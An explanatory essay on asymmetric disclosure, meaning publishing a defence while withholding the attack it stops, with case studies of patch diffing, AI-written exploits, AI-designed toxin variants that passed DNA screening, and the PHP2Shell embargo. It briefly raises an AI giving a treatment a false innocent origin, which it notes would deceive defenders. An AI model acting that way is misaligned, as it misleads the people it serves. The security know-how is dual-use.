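# Asymmetric disclosure: sharing defensive knowledge while withholding offensive knowledge

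## What is asymmetric disclosure, and why would an AI practise it?

Asymmetric disclosure means releasing a defence while withholding the attack it stops. A laboratory practises it when it publishes a vaccine but not the details of the engineered virus it feared. A software company practises it when it ships a fix without describing the flaw. Biologists, computer security researchers and philosophers have argued for decades over how much a discoverer of dangerous knowledge should publish, and asymmetric disclosure is one of several answers. An AI system might also find an attack and design the defence on its own, and it would then have to decide what to tell people.

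### One discovery, three choices

Suppose an AI doing medical research discovers that almost anyone could kill a very large number of people with cheap materials sold in every town. Governments cannot realistically take those materials away. During the same research, the AI designs a treatment that would prevent the harm if people took it beforehand. It can disclose both findings, disclose neither, or release the treatment and keep the attack secret.

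There is a reasonable case for disclosing everything. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) discusses a 2001 paper by Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations and ended up with a modified mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and critics thought that publishing the result could only endanger people. The Australian government leaned towards publication partly because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without seeing the danger. Some experts later credited the paper with showing that vaccines alone would not be enough and with prompting work on drugs. Openness can therefore warn people who might cause harm by accident and encourage others to work on defences. It would do less good in the case of the medical AI, which already has a treatment, though outsiders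 could still check and improve it. It would also do more harm, because the attack is so easy.

Withholding information can also hinder defenders. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because nobody had an antitoxin. Lewis and colleagues point out that this decision also kept most other laboratories from working on one. When some of those laboratories later received strains of the bacterium, they found that the toxin was less novel than the original papers had claimed and that an existing antitoxin neutralized it. This was close to the reverse of asymmetric disclosure, because the researchers announced a danger but withheld what defenders needed to assess it.

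People who work on these problems see reasons both to share information and to withhold it. One specialist in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a collection of views on biosecurity, thinks the field underestimates bad actors and has to talk about threats, but also warns against giving away recipes or very specific ideas.

Releasing only the treatment is an attempt to avoid the choice. In an early statement of the idea, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers could give a release a "defensive bias" by putting extra effort into defensive tools and publishing those. Lewis and colleagues offer a similar rule for biology, which is to disclose in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. Both papers state the aim in a sentence or two and leave open how often anyone can achieve it.

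### Black balls and information hazards

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care or wisdom. His main illustration is "easy nukes", a counterfactual history in which anybody can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery.

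The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, it says that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly today's, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone abhors, no dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered badly for it. By devastation Bostrom means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question,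 though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

The few people with destructive motives matter most when deciding what to disclose, because anything the medical AI tells everyone also reaches them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which would be more than eight thousand people in a population of eight billion.

Bostrom's general remedies are drastic. He proposes far more effective preventive policing, which could mean constant surveillance of everybody, and much stronger global governance. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* grants for the sake of argument that black balls exist but still denies that ubiquitous surveillance would help. Asymmetric disclosure would be a milder remedy. In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability begins when somebody discovers the easy method and ends when protective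 technology makes it affordable to prevent unacceptable damage. A discoverer who could spread the protection while still the only one with the method would end the vulnerability before anyone else could exploit it. This resembles, on a small scale, differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

What exactly should the discoverer hold back? Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, supplies a vocabulary. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may do harm or help someone to do it. He sorts such hazards partly by the form the information takes:

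- A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- An idea hazard lies in a general thought that a capable person can develop without further help. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb.
- An attention hazard arises when somebody points to a potent idea, even one already in print. An attacker faces a vast search through possible ways of doing harm, and the pointing shortens it.

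For the medical AI, the recipe is a data hazard, and the idea that those materials could kill is an idea hazard. Keeping the recipe secret does not necessarily keep the idea secret, because a good chemist can tell from a treatment that blocks a particular chemical process that somebody was worried about that process.

### The definition and its three requirements

In asymmetric disclosure, someone who knows a secret attack, S, releases a countermeasure derived from it, C, but withholds S. The countermeasure may be a patch, a vaccine, a drug, a filter or a protective habit. The audience contains both defenders and attackers, and the discloser cannot speak to the defenders without the attackers overhearing. The aim is to help the defenders without informing the attackers. This works only if C protects people, C reveals little about S, and the recipients have good reason to use C.

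Writers on secrecy take protection for granted more easily than any other requirement. Shevlane and Dafoe list cases where no cheap and effective defence exists. There was still no HIV vaccine when they wrote. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and saw no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys. Even an existing defence has to reach people, and a change to a website's code spreads far more easily than a new lock on every door. A known defence may also discourage attackers. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a report by the American policy research organization RAND that treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence.

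How much C reveals depends on how closely it is tied to S. Shevlane and Dafoe use "transferability" for the ease with which knowledge useful to one side converts into knowledge useful to the other. For instance, the design of a detection system can help an attacker avoid detection. Bostrom's urn can also illustrate this. He suggests imagining strings between some of the balls, so that pulling one out drags others after it, and a short string may connect a countermeasure to S. The string for a bomb shelter is very long. Its builder needs to know about blast and fallout but nothing about enriching uranium, so the plans don't help a bomb-maker. A shelter is also a poor defence against a nuclear weapon, which suggests that a countermeasure made to fit S closely may protect better but reveal more.

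Secrecy hurts the defenders themselves by weakening the recipients' grounds for using C. In the "easy nukes" story, the physicist Leo Szilard, who in real life conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, wants his colleagues to stop publishing. Few will listen unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the secret. An AI that asks a population to take a treatment against an unnamed threat is in much the same position. People also have reason to distrust anyone who decides what they may know, because policies that restrict information have often served special interests, as Bostrom observes in *Information Hazards*.

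A rough inequality shows how the requirements trade off. Let *p* be the chance that some attacker gets hold of S if the AI stays silent, and *q* the chance if it releases C. Let *e* be the share of the harm that C prevents for a person who uses it, and *u* the share of people who use it. If the harm is proportional to what remains unprevented, releasing C beats silence when

*q* × (1 − *e* × *u*) < *p*

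As a hypothetical example, a treatment that prevents 90 per cent of the harm and reaches 80 per cent of people removes 72 per cent of the damage. The release is then worth making if it multiplies the attackers' chance of getting S by less than about 3.6. If distrust limits uptake to 30 per cent, that threshold drops to about 1.4, so less leakage is tolerable when trust is low.

The value of *p* matters just as much. If nobody else would ever find S, almost any leak would do more harm than good, and the AI should say nothing. If an attacker already has an even chance of finding S, the treatment with 80 per cent uptake is worth releasing even if it reveals S completely, because 0.28 is less than 0.5. The case for asymmetric disclosure over silence or full openness is strongest between these two extremes. The inequality leaves out a lot, including attackers who study C and adapt their attack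 to it.

### Telling the defenders first, and refusing to talk

A recent biological case was mostly not asymmetric disclosure, although it looks like it. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues used AI to produce alternative genetic codes for the toxin ricin. According to The Tech (2025), they sent the sequences to four companies that make DNA to order, and virtually all the potentially harmful ones passed the companies' safety screening. The biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them against distributing the paper. The project grew to more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

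Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that the team then worked in confidence for ten months with partners including DNA companies and biosecurity organizations to develop patches for the screening software. The researchers waited until the patches were in wide use before publishing in *Science* in October 2025. A non-profit organization holds the most sensitive data and code, and a committee of experts vets each person who requests them. According to WBHM, the patched software still misses a small fraction of the variants.

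The public got something like asymmetric disclosure here, since it gained better screening without the full details of how to beat the old kind. But the people who built the defence knew about the attack, which makes this an embargo. Where an embargo is possible, it has clear advantages, because defenders who understand the attack can test and repair the countermeasure. It works well when a few identifiable companies can stop the threat, but it suits the medical AI badly, because the defenders in that case are everyone who might need the treatment. Asymmetric disclosure is for cases where there are too many defenders to trust with S, or where S is too dangerous to share even with a few.

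Refusing to discuss a topic may also keep S from the attackers, but unlike asymmetric disclosure, it gives the defenders nothing, so they are just as exposed if the attackers find S another way. Refusal makes sense when no countermeasure exists, or when sharing any available countermeasure would reveal too much.

### Why an AI in particular

Human discoverers can seldom take this course alone. The person who finds an attack usually lacks the skill, money or time to build the defence, and so has to explain the attack to others who can. By withholding the sequence, the botulinum researchers also limited who could work on a countermeasure or check whether anyone needed a new one. An AI that could both find the attack and build the defence would not need to explain S to anyone to get C made.

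An AI might also do more harm by publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. The zone includes more highly capable people when only a handful of brilliant scientists could have made the discovery, and more people with little skill when the discovery is easy to use. If an attack were easy to carry out but only a very capable AI could have found it, nearly everybody would be in the zone.

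Bostrom calls censorship at best a stopgap, because other people will rediscover what one discoverer hides, and other AI systems may do so sooner. Withholding offensive knowledge can delay its spread, but the delay is useful only if the countermeasure spreads in the meantime.

The only evidence on whether any of this would work comes from human institutions and present AI systems, because nobody has watched an AI far more capable than people find a black ball and decide what to publish. The human record may mislead in either direction. Its scientists and engineers were usually only a little ahead of their rivals, so it may exaggerate how quickly others would rediscover an AI's secret. But their attackers mostly had no AI to help them work backwards from a countermeasure to the attack, so it may also understate how much a published defence would reveal. The record leans towards failures, because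 a secret that nobody uncovered leaves no case to study. It can show how far patients trust doctors, or customers trust software companies, but not how far people would trust a machine that knows much more than they do and will not explain itself.

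## When does a defence reveal the attack it stops?

Most countermeasures reveal more about the attack they stop than a bomb shelter does about the bomb. As a rough guide, the more kinds of attack a countermeasure stops, the less it reveals about any one of them.

### General, class-level and specific countermeasures

A general countermeasure works against many unrelated attacks. Ventilation dilutes airborne germs of any kind, and a respirator filters them. In software, a memory-safe programming language prevents programs from reading or writing memory they should not touch, which rules out many flaws before anyone has found them. A class-level countermeasure, such as a drug that blocks an enzyme needed by a whole family of viruses, works against one family of attacks. A specific countermeasure works against a single attack. Examples are a patch for one flaw, a vaccine antigen (the part of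 a pathogen that trains the immune system) from one strain, and a signature (the pattern by which antivirus software recognises one malicious program). The boundaries are loose. A memory-safe language does not prevent the use of stolen passwords, for example, so it could also count as a class-level countermeasure that covers a very large class.

A defence reveals something about the attack it stops if its designer would have built it differently to stop another attack. Someone worried about smallpox and someone worried about influenza could order the same respirator, so it doesn't reveal which disease the buyer feared. Vaccines against the two diseases would differ in exactly the features that distinguish the viruses. Making a defence more specific therefore usually makes it both more precise and more revealing. To hit one target and leave everything else alone, a designer has to build some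 description of the target into the defence, and anyone who obtains the defence obtains that description.

Even a general countermeasure can reveal something through its timing and place, as it would if a government suddenly handed out respirators in a single city. Conversely, a specific patch may reveal little if it arrives among thousands of unrelated changes. General countermeasures are expensive, since somebody has to refit the buildings or rewrite the old programs, and they may protect less well against the one attack that matters. A discloser in a hurry may have only a specific countermeasure to offer.

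### Measuring the leak

Computer scientists who study how secrets escape from software have a standard measure of leakage. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) treats a system as a communication channel, with the secret as its input and whatever outsiders can observe as its output. The leak is the outsiders' initial uncertainty minus their remaining uncertainty. Applied to an attack S and a countermeasure C, this gives

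*I*(S; C) = *H*(S) − *H*(S | C)

Here *H*(S) is an attacker's uncertainty about S before the release, and *H*(S | C) is the uncertainty left after seeing C. The difference is called mutual information, which *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) describes as the adversary's gain from the observation. All three are measured in bits. Each bit gained halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so 1,024 possibilities amount to 10 bits of uncertainty.

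Suppose an attacker knows that one of a program's 1,024 components has a flaw, but not which one, and needs a day to examine each. The search will take 512.5 days on average. When the company ships a fix, the attacker compares the old and new versions and narrows the flaw down to 8 components. That leaves 3 bits of uncertainty and an expected search of 4.5 days, so the fix has leaked 7 bits and shortened the search more than a hundredfold. Even a fix that leaked only 5 bits, half of the original 10 bits of uncertainty, would leave just 32 components and an expected search of 16.5 days. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) derives a general correspondence for programs between the leak in bits, the chance of guessing the secret and the expected number of guesses.

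One weakness of the measure is that it is an average. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that an average suits an engineer who will use a channel many times, but not a defender whose adversary sees one output. The paper describes an alternative, min-entropy leakage, which measures how much an observation improves the adversary's chance of guessing right.

The two measures can give very different results. One company's fixes might always cut the list of suspects from 1,024 components to 512, while its rival's fixes reveal nothing nine times out of ten and identify the component outright the tenth time. Both companies leak 1 bit on average. An attacker's first guess succeeds about 0.2 per cent of the time against the first company and about 10 per cent of the time against the rival, yet the average search takes 256.5 days against the first company and about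 461 against the rival. The rival's record looks better if the aim is to gain time for installing an ordinary patch, but far worse if a single success would be a catastrophe.

### The cost of working backwards

A more serious weakness is that mutual information doesn't account for the computation needed to extract information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but an interceptor who can't decrypt them learns next to nothing.

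In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, treated "theoretical secrecy", where the enemy has unlimited time and manpower, separately from "practical secrecy". He calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted text are enough to determine the solution of a simple substitution cipher, in which each letter of the alphabet stands for another. But two ciphers with equally large sets of keys can both have a unique solution after the same amount of text and still take very different amounts of labour to solve. In practice, the labour of recovering S from C protects S.

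Xu and colleagues account for the observer's limits. They specify a set *V* of prediction methods the observer can use, then measure how much better the best method in *V* predicts the secret with the observation than without it. They call this improvement *V*-information. If *V* contains every possible method, *V*-information equals ordinary mutual information. For asymmetric disclosure, *V* would be the set of prediction methods a given attacker can apply to C, so a countermeasure's leak would have to be measured separately for each kind of attacker.

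The usable leak can grow after the release of C. Processing data cannot increase ordinary mutual information, but it can increase *V*-information, as decrypting a message does. If an expert explains what a patch changed, or a programmer releases a better analysis tool, the same patch becomes more revealing to everyone less expert. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), which applies *V*-information to machine learning in physics, notes that the order in which learners with limited computing power receive data can affect what they are able to learn. Someone releasing several countermeasures might therefore have to consider their order too.

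The measure can also differ by direction. Modern cryptography relies on the assumption that some functions are one-way, meaning that they are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Ideally, an AI could derive the countermeasure C from S, but nobody could recover S from C. Cryptographers choose functions for this property, whereas drug designers choose molecules that are safe and effective, so it is mostly luck if the threat is also hard to infer from the drug.

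In the example of the 1,024 components, how much the fix helps an attacker depends on the attacker's skill. An attacker who is already searching, and who examines one component a day, has about a 3 per cent chance of finding the flaw in the next 30 days if the company stays silent. If the company releases the fix, that attacker is certain to find the flaw within eight days. By the inequality in the previous section, releasing the fix is then better than silence over those 30 days only if it prevents more than 97 per cent of the harm. An attacker with a tool that examines 100 components a day finds the flaw within 11 days whether or not the company releases anything, so releasing a fix that protects anyone at all is better than silence. An attacker who cannot examine a component gains nothing from the leak. The slow attacker gains most, and is in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".

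The result also depends on the period considered. Over three years, even the slow attacker would get through all 1,024 components, so silence would only have delayed the harm. The calculation also assumes that the attacker already knows there is a flaw to look for, but a release may be what first reveals that.

### When the two can be separated

A discloser has the best chance of sharing a defence without revealing the attack it stops when the same defence works against many attacks. Shannon remarked that the keys a sender might have used matter as much to the enemy as the one actually used, because a cipher's secrecy comes entirely from those other possibilities. Similarly, an attack can stay secret only if other attacks would have led to the same defence. If a drug works against 200 related viruses that are all equally plausible threats, an attacker who studies the drug still has 200 candidates.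 If only one of them could plausibly serve as a weapon, the attacker can rule out the other 199.

Separation also works when getting from C back to S is hard for the people likely to try it. As the search example shows, "hard" must mean slow compared with the time it takes to protect people.

A further condition is that C keeps working after the attacker understands it. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system and lacks only the key, an assumption he called "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic". If a defence works only while attackers misunderstand it, the discloser must keep its workings secret as well as the attack, and cannot safely give it to millions of people. A patch usually meets this condition, because a repaired flaw stays repaired even if an attacker studies the patch. But the patch can also lead the attacker to the flaw, which remains on every computer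 whose owner has not installed it. A respirator does well on all three conditions.

If a defence needs a description of its target to work, sharing the defence also shares that description. Antivirus software that looks for one malicious program must hold a pattern taken from that program, and a vaccine against one strain must expose the immune system to part of that strain or a close imitation.

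Asymmetric disclosure is also difficult when nobody can test C without S, as happened with the botulinum toxin. An AI that withholds S can run the tests itself and report success, but outsiders who want to repeat them need the attack or a harmless substitute for it. The discloser then has to share S with some testers, as Microsoft's team did with its partners, or ask people to trust the results.

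### Swire's pit and wall

These conditions concern what an attacker can learn from a single release. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, studied what happens when attackers can try repeatedly and share what they learn. His September 2001 paper, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, set out to explain why soldiers hide their defences while programmers insist that there is "no security through obscurity".

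Swire contrasts a high wall, which works even though everyone can see it, with a pit covered by leaves. The pit works on the first trespasser, but one who survives will walk around it next time and may tell others. On his account, hiding a defence helps when attackers have not attacked before, when they learn little from an attack, and when they can't pass on what they learn. Swire reduces all three to how closely each attack resembles a first attack. He adds that, in the longer run, openness lets outsiders find and repair weaknesses, so hiding makes more sense when there is nothing left that they could help improve.

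Secrecy works poorly for software on almost every count. Trying an attack takes almost no effort, and Swire cites a US military report of more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers. He imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which trigger a trap that permanently freezes the program. The traps would deter somebody with a single copy, but a hacker with many copies can lose one after another until something works, while others around the world do the same and post their results. Complex programs also contain many bugs, and the people best able to find them often work outside the organisation that wrote the program.

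Swire's argument about patches bears most directly on asymmetric disclosure. He argues that secrecy fails when very large numbers of people must learn the secret to fix their machines. A company that wants to keep a flaw secret still has to get the patch to everyone who uses the program. Even if it told only authorised technicians how to apply the patch, thousands or perhaps millions of people would need to know, and Swire doubts that they would keep the nature of the flaw to themselves.

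That argument is now partly out of date. Software often updates itself over the internet, as Shevlane and Dafoe note, so a user can receive a repair without learning anything about the flaw, as asymmetric disclosure requires. But attackers also receive the update and can take it apart to find the flaw. The worry is now about what the patch reveals, rather than about technicians talking, as Swire feared.

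Swire allows several exceptions. It can be right to delay an announcement until a patch exists, because his interviews with security experts suggested that knowledge of new attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers were "script kiddies", who followed somebody else's instructions and got stuck if a step failed. Experts could therefore describe a flaw abstractly enough to inform professionals without helping script kiddies. That protection would disappear if an AI assistant could fix the failed step for them. Defenders can also make attackers' old knowledge useless by changing the defence. For example, Swire suggests shipping a program in many subtly different versions, so that an attack learned on one copy may fail on the next.

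Hidden surveillance is another exception, because a trespasser can walk past a concealed camera without noticing it. The owner reveals the camera by acting on what it records. During the First World War, British intelligence decrypted a German telegram that offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Publishing it could have shown the Germans that the British were reading their codes, so the British supplied what Shannon calls a might-have-been by making the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government. An AI that released a treatment with a false but plausible innocent origin would be doing something similar, and would also deceive the defenders.

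Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, arranged the possibilities by how much disclosure helps each side:

| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| **Much help to defenders** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Little help to defenders** | Public domain | Military secrecy |

Shevlane and Dafoe address much the same question with their offence-defence balance, the relative benefit of an item of knowledge to attackers and defenders. Asymmetric disclosure divides one discovery into two items, S and C, and tries to put them in different cells of the table. S belongs on the right. The discloser hopes that C belongs at the top left, but C moves further right the more of S can be recovered from it.

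Placing C correctly requires estimating how much attackers will learn, which Swire's model calls *L*. Adam Shostack, a security specialist, objected in Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) that *L* is harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and that defenders who set it too low make bad decisions, for instance by assuming that attackers will need weeks. Swire agreed that *L* is often hard to estimate. He also took from Shostack's comments the idea that a hacker, unlike an investor trying to beat the stock market, may need only adequate information and can work out the rest by trial and error. This weakens any measure of leakage about S alone, because an attacker who studies C could kill people with a cruder, related attack without recovering the exact one the AI found.

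The discloser's estimate may instead be biased towards secrecy. Swire cites repeated studies finding that US government agencies classify too much, and argues that a company with monopoly power will tend to hide more than is good for everyone else. In his example, openness costs a software maker $100 and saves each of 100 customers $10, so the maker stays silent even though disclosure would leave society $900 better off. An AI that alone knows S has this kind of monopoly, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether its estimate of the danger was honest or self-serving.

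By Swire's test, the medical AI's secret would be hard to keep once the treatment was on sale, unless the chemistry is very hard to reverse-engineer. Anyone could buy a dose, analyse it, and try again with another if they failed, and chemists could publish what they found.

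## Can a software fix be published without exposing the flaw?

Anyone with both the old and new versions of a program can compare them to see what a fix changed, which security specialists call patch diffing. The company needs the flaw to stay hidden only until most users have installed the fix, but AI has made that harder by shortening the time attackers need to find the flaw this way.

### How patch comparison works

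The attacker starts by listing the differences between the versions before and after the fix. For open-source software this takes seconds, because the project publishes readable code and standard tools mark every changed line. For other programs the attacker usually has only machine code, and must match each function (a self-contained piece of the program) with its counterpart in the other version to find the changes.

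Most changes in an ordinary update have nothing to do with security, so the attacker looks for the few that might fix a flaw. A new check is a good clue. If the new version refuses file names longer than 200 characters and the old one accepted them, the old version probably mishandles long names. The attacker still has to work out how an outsider could get a long name to that part of the program and what happens when it arrives, but can do both by experimenting on a private copy of the old version.

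Turning a flaw into a useful attack can take much longer than finding it. An attacker can often crash a program easily, which puts a service out of action ("denial of service"), but making the program run the attacker's own commands ("remote code execution") is usually much harder.

In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues automatically generated exploits, or working attacks, for five Microsoft programs from the patches that fixed them. Fastly, a company that carries and filters web traffic, says in *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* that comparing a patched program with its earlier version is now routine, and that attackers often do it within hours of a release.

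### From days to minutes

In 2026 Himanshu Anand, a firewall analyst at Cloudflare, tried the same thing using a language model and a set of security patches for React, a widely used framework for building websites. He had a working exploit in 30 minutes. Experienced specialists used to need days for this, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. The model did most of the work, including explaining the changes, finding the vulnerable code and writing the attack.

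The experiment was narrower than the headline suggests. Anand first read React's public post about the fixes, so he wasn't working from the code alone. He attacked a test application on his own machine, and the exploit only caused a denial of service. It was also one trial by a skilled person. Still, almost no administrator would have finished updating within half an hour.

Cloudflare's *Changelog* explains that blocking rules written for earlier React flaws detected the underlying attack patterns generically, so they also worked against the new denial-of-service flaws in that batch. Because these class-level countermeasures were in place before anyone published the new patches, they could not have revealed what the patches contained. But Cloudflare could not use rules of this kind to block attacks on several of the other flaws.

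A more serious React flaw, known as React2Shell, allowed remote code execution. Lachlan Davidson reported it to Meta on 29 November 2025, and the fix came out on 3 December. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025) notes that a working public exploit began circulating about 30 hours after the release. But *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* (Cloudflare, 2025) records scanning and exploitation attempts within hours of the announcement, though some of those attempts may have used attacks that didn't work. Neither React case shows the typical time from patch to exploit, because both became known for their speed.

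A patch can also lead people to flaws that it doesn't fix. About a week after the React2Shell fix, React (2025) announced two more vulnerabilities that researchers had found while trying to exploit the patches. The original fix still prevented remote code execution, but users who had just updated had to update again. Disclosers will underestimate how much a patch reveals if they consider only the original flaw.

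### PHP2Shell: ten weeks of secrecy

The best-documented recent attempt to keep a flaw secret until everyone could fix it involved PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70 per cent of websites. Its maintainers had known about an underlying weakness since 2024. They didn't see it as urgent, and they debated how to repair it without breaking other people's extensions, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

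On 30 July 2026 the Californian security firm Calif began auditing PHP at the PHP Foundation's request, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. On 11 August a Calif researcher found a way to exploit a flaw in PHP, and OpenAI's researchers found it later the same day. The security firm Wiz then independently found another flaw. The two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider take over a web server without a password. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the repair took two months because it required major changes to PHP's engine.

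This was an embargo, like Microsoft's work on DNA screening. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) confirms that Linux distributors received the patches in advance. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, said close to 100 vendors were in the embargo.

Details of the flaw may have leaked before anything about it was public. On 17 October an Amazon honeypot, a decoy computer that records attacks, received a PHP2Shell exploitation attempt from an address belonging to a commercial anonymization network. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the attempt probably came from a malicious actor, and that nobody knew how the actor had got the information. Someone who knew about the flaw under the embargo could have leaked it, or the attacker could have found it independently.

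An account by Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, makes the second possibility easy to believe. Eric L. Barnes (2026) summarizes it in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. On 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, the company found the same issue with its own tools and an advanced AI model, using a basic prompt that asked for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. It received the full details the next day. If Lorenc is right, a hint that named only the program was enough for a well-equipped firm to find the flaw. However, one of Calif's researchers has cautioned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts", according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

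On 20 October a similar hint reached everyone. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* combines the PHP Foundation's postmortem with Fastly's own traffic records to show what happened next:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers spread on forums and social media, with a wrong release time and severity score but no technical details |
| 19:30 | PHP publishes an advance notice and moves the release forward by a day |
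| about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working, then deletes it, but copies circulate |
| about 23:00 | Advice on temporary protection, shared with a few critical infrastructure providers, may have leaked |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first request from a tool named after the flaws |
| 05:11 | Fastly sees the first request from what became the most widespread exploit kit |
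| 07:41 | Chainguard publishes ready-to-run software images that contain the fix |
| 14:00 | Scheduled time of PHP's coordinated release |

A self-employed consultant with no connection to the organisations involved was one of the first to post the catalogue numbers. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, he says a contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her own contact had told her the same. He had wanted to warn other administrators.

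PHP's advance notice gave the release date and the severity of the flaws, but no details. PHP also reserved the right to release earlier if details became public or evidence of active exploitation appeared, according to the notice as quoted in TechRadar's *Website admins across the world bracing for impact* (2026). The Foundation said it moved the release forward by only one day to get the fix out quickly while leaving distributors time to package it, as relayed in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026).

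The Foundation blamed Chainguard for letting attackers analyse the fix more than six hours before other users could get it. That was dangerous, but patch comparison can't explain the first attacks, because the first named tool and the first exploit kit both appeared before Chainguard's images. Calif's video is a more plausible cause, since the first tool appeared about eight hours after it, but Fastly declined to guess what had prompted any particular tool.

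### Millions of attempts, and how many break-ins?

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it. The count reached hundreds of thousands within two hours and soon passed a million, according to DonanımHaber's *Cloudflare, PHP açıklarına karşı koruma sağladı*.

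These numbers are weak evidence of how many servers attackers broke into. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after PHP2Shell, and the senders labelled about a third of them as defensive checks. Fastly also tested two patterns that people were sharing as signs of PHP2Shell. In the hour it measured, 98.6 per cent of the matches for one pattern and 99.9 per cent for the other were attempts to use React2Shell, for which a fix had been available for more than ten months. A successful PHP2Shell attack can also look the same as a failed one from outside the server.

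The PHP Foundation had seen no successful exploitation by 24 October, according to a WIRED report relayed by The Vanguard USA. An attacker needed to know the exact version and build of PHP on the target, and also had to get past a common protection that puts a program's code and data at random places in memory each time it runs. One researcher told TechRadar that most of the public exploits didn't work reliably on real systems, but expected them to improve.

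In less than a month, PHP2Shell no longer looked like mostly a scare, because the attackers had improved or better ones had taken over. Check Point reported attacks on its security gateways from 30 October, in which intruders installed backdoors and even destructive tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Attackers also targeted Palo Alto Networks firewalls. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers breached a network affiliated with the US government.

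Defenders had about nine days between the fix and the first of the Check Point attacks. Most of that delay probably came from the difficulty of exploiting the flaw, which was already public because PHP had published full technical advisories with the fix. An open-source project gains little by withholding such details, because anyone can read the changed code.

As with React, more flaws followed. On 19 November PHP fixed another 18, seven of them critical, though the flaws required unusual settings. Several were in session handling and error reporting, which PHP's October advisory had named as routes for the original attack. The advisory may have led researchers there, but so many people were examining PHP that they might have found these flaws anyway.

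### Should a company protect its own customers first?

Fastly's objection to acting early applies to filters as well as patches. Companies such as Fastly and Cloudflare can inspect requests to a website and block those that look like attacks. When a new blocking rule goes live across a large network, anybody can send test requests and see which ones get through. Fastly argues that an attacker can infer from the results what the rule detects, and therefore what the vulnerability is. The attacker can then target sites that the rule doesn't protect, or look for a version of the attack that it misses.

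Each test request reveals at most one bit about a filter's rule, because the network either blocks the request or lets it through. Ten well-chosen requests could in principle pick out one of 1,024 equally likely patterns, so a prober can learn a rule quickly. But the prober learns only which requests the company considers suspicious, and still has to work out what such a request does to the software behind the filter. PHP2Shell left a lot to work out because, according to Fastly, the attack contained no fixed text to look for and depended on making a request fail at exactly the wrong moment.

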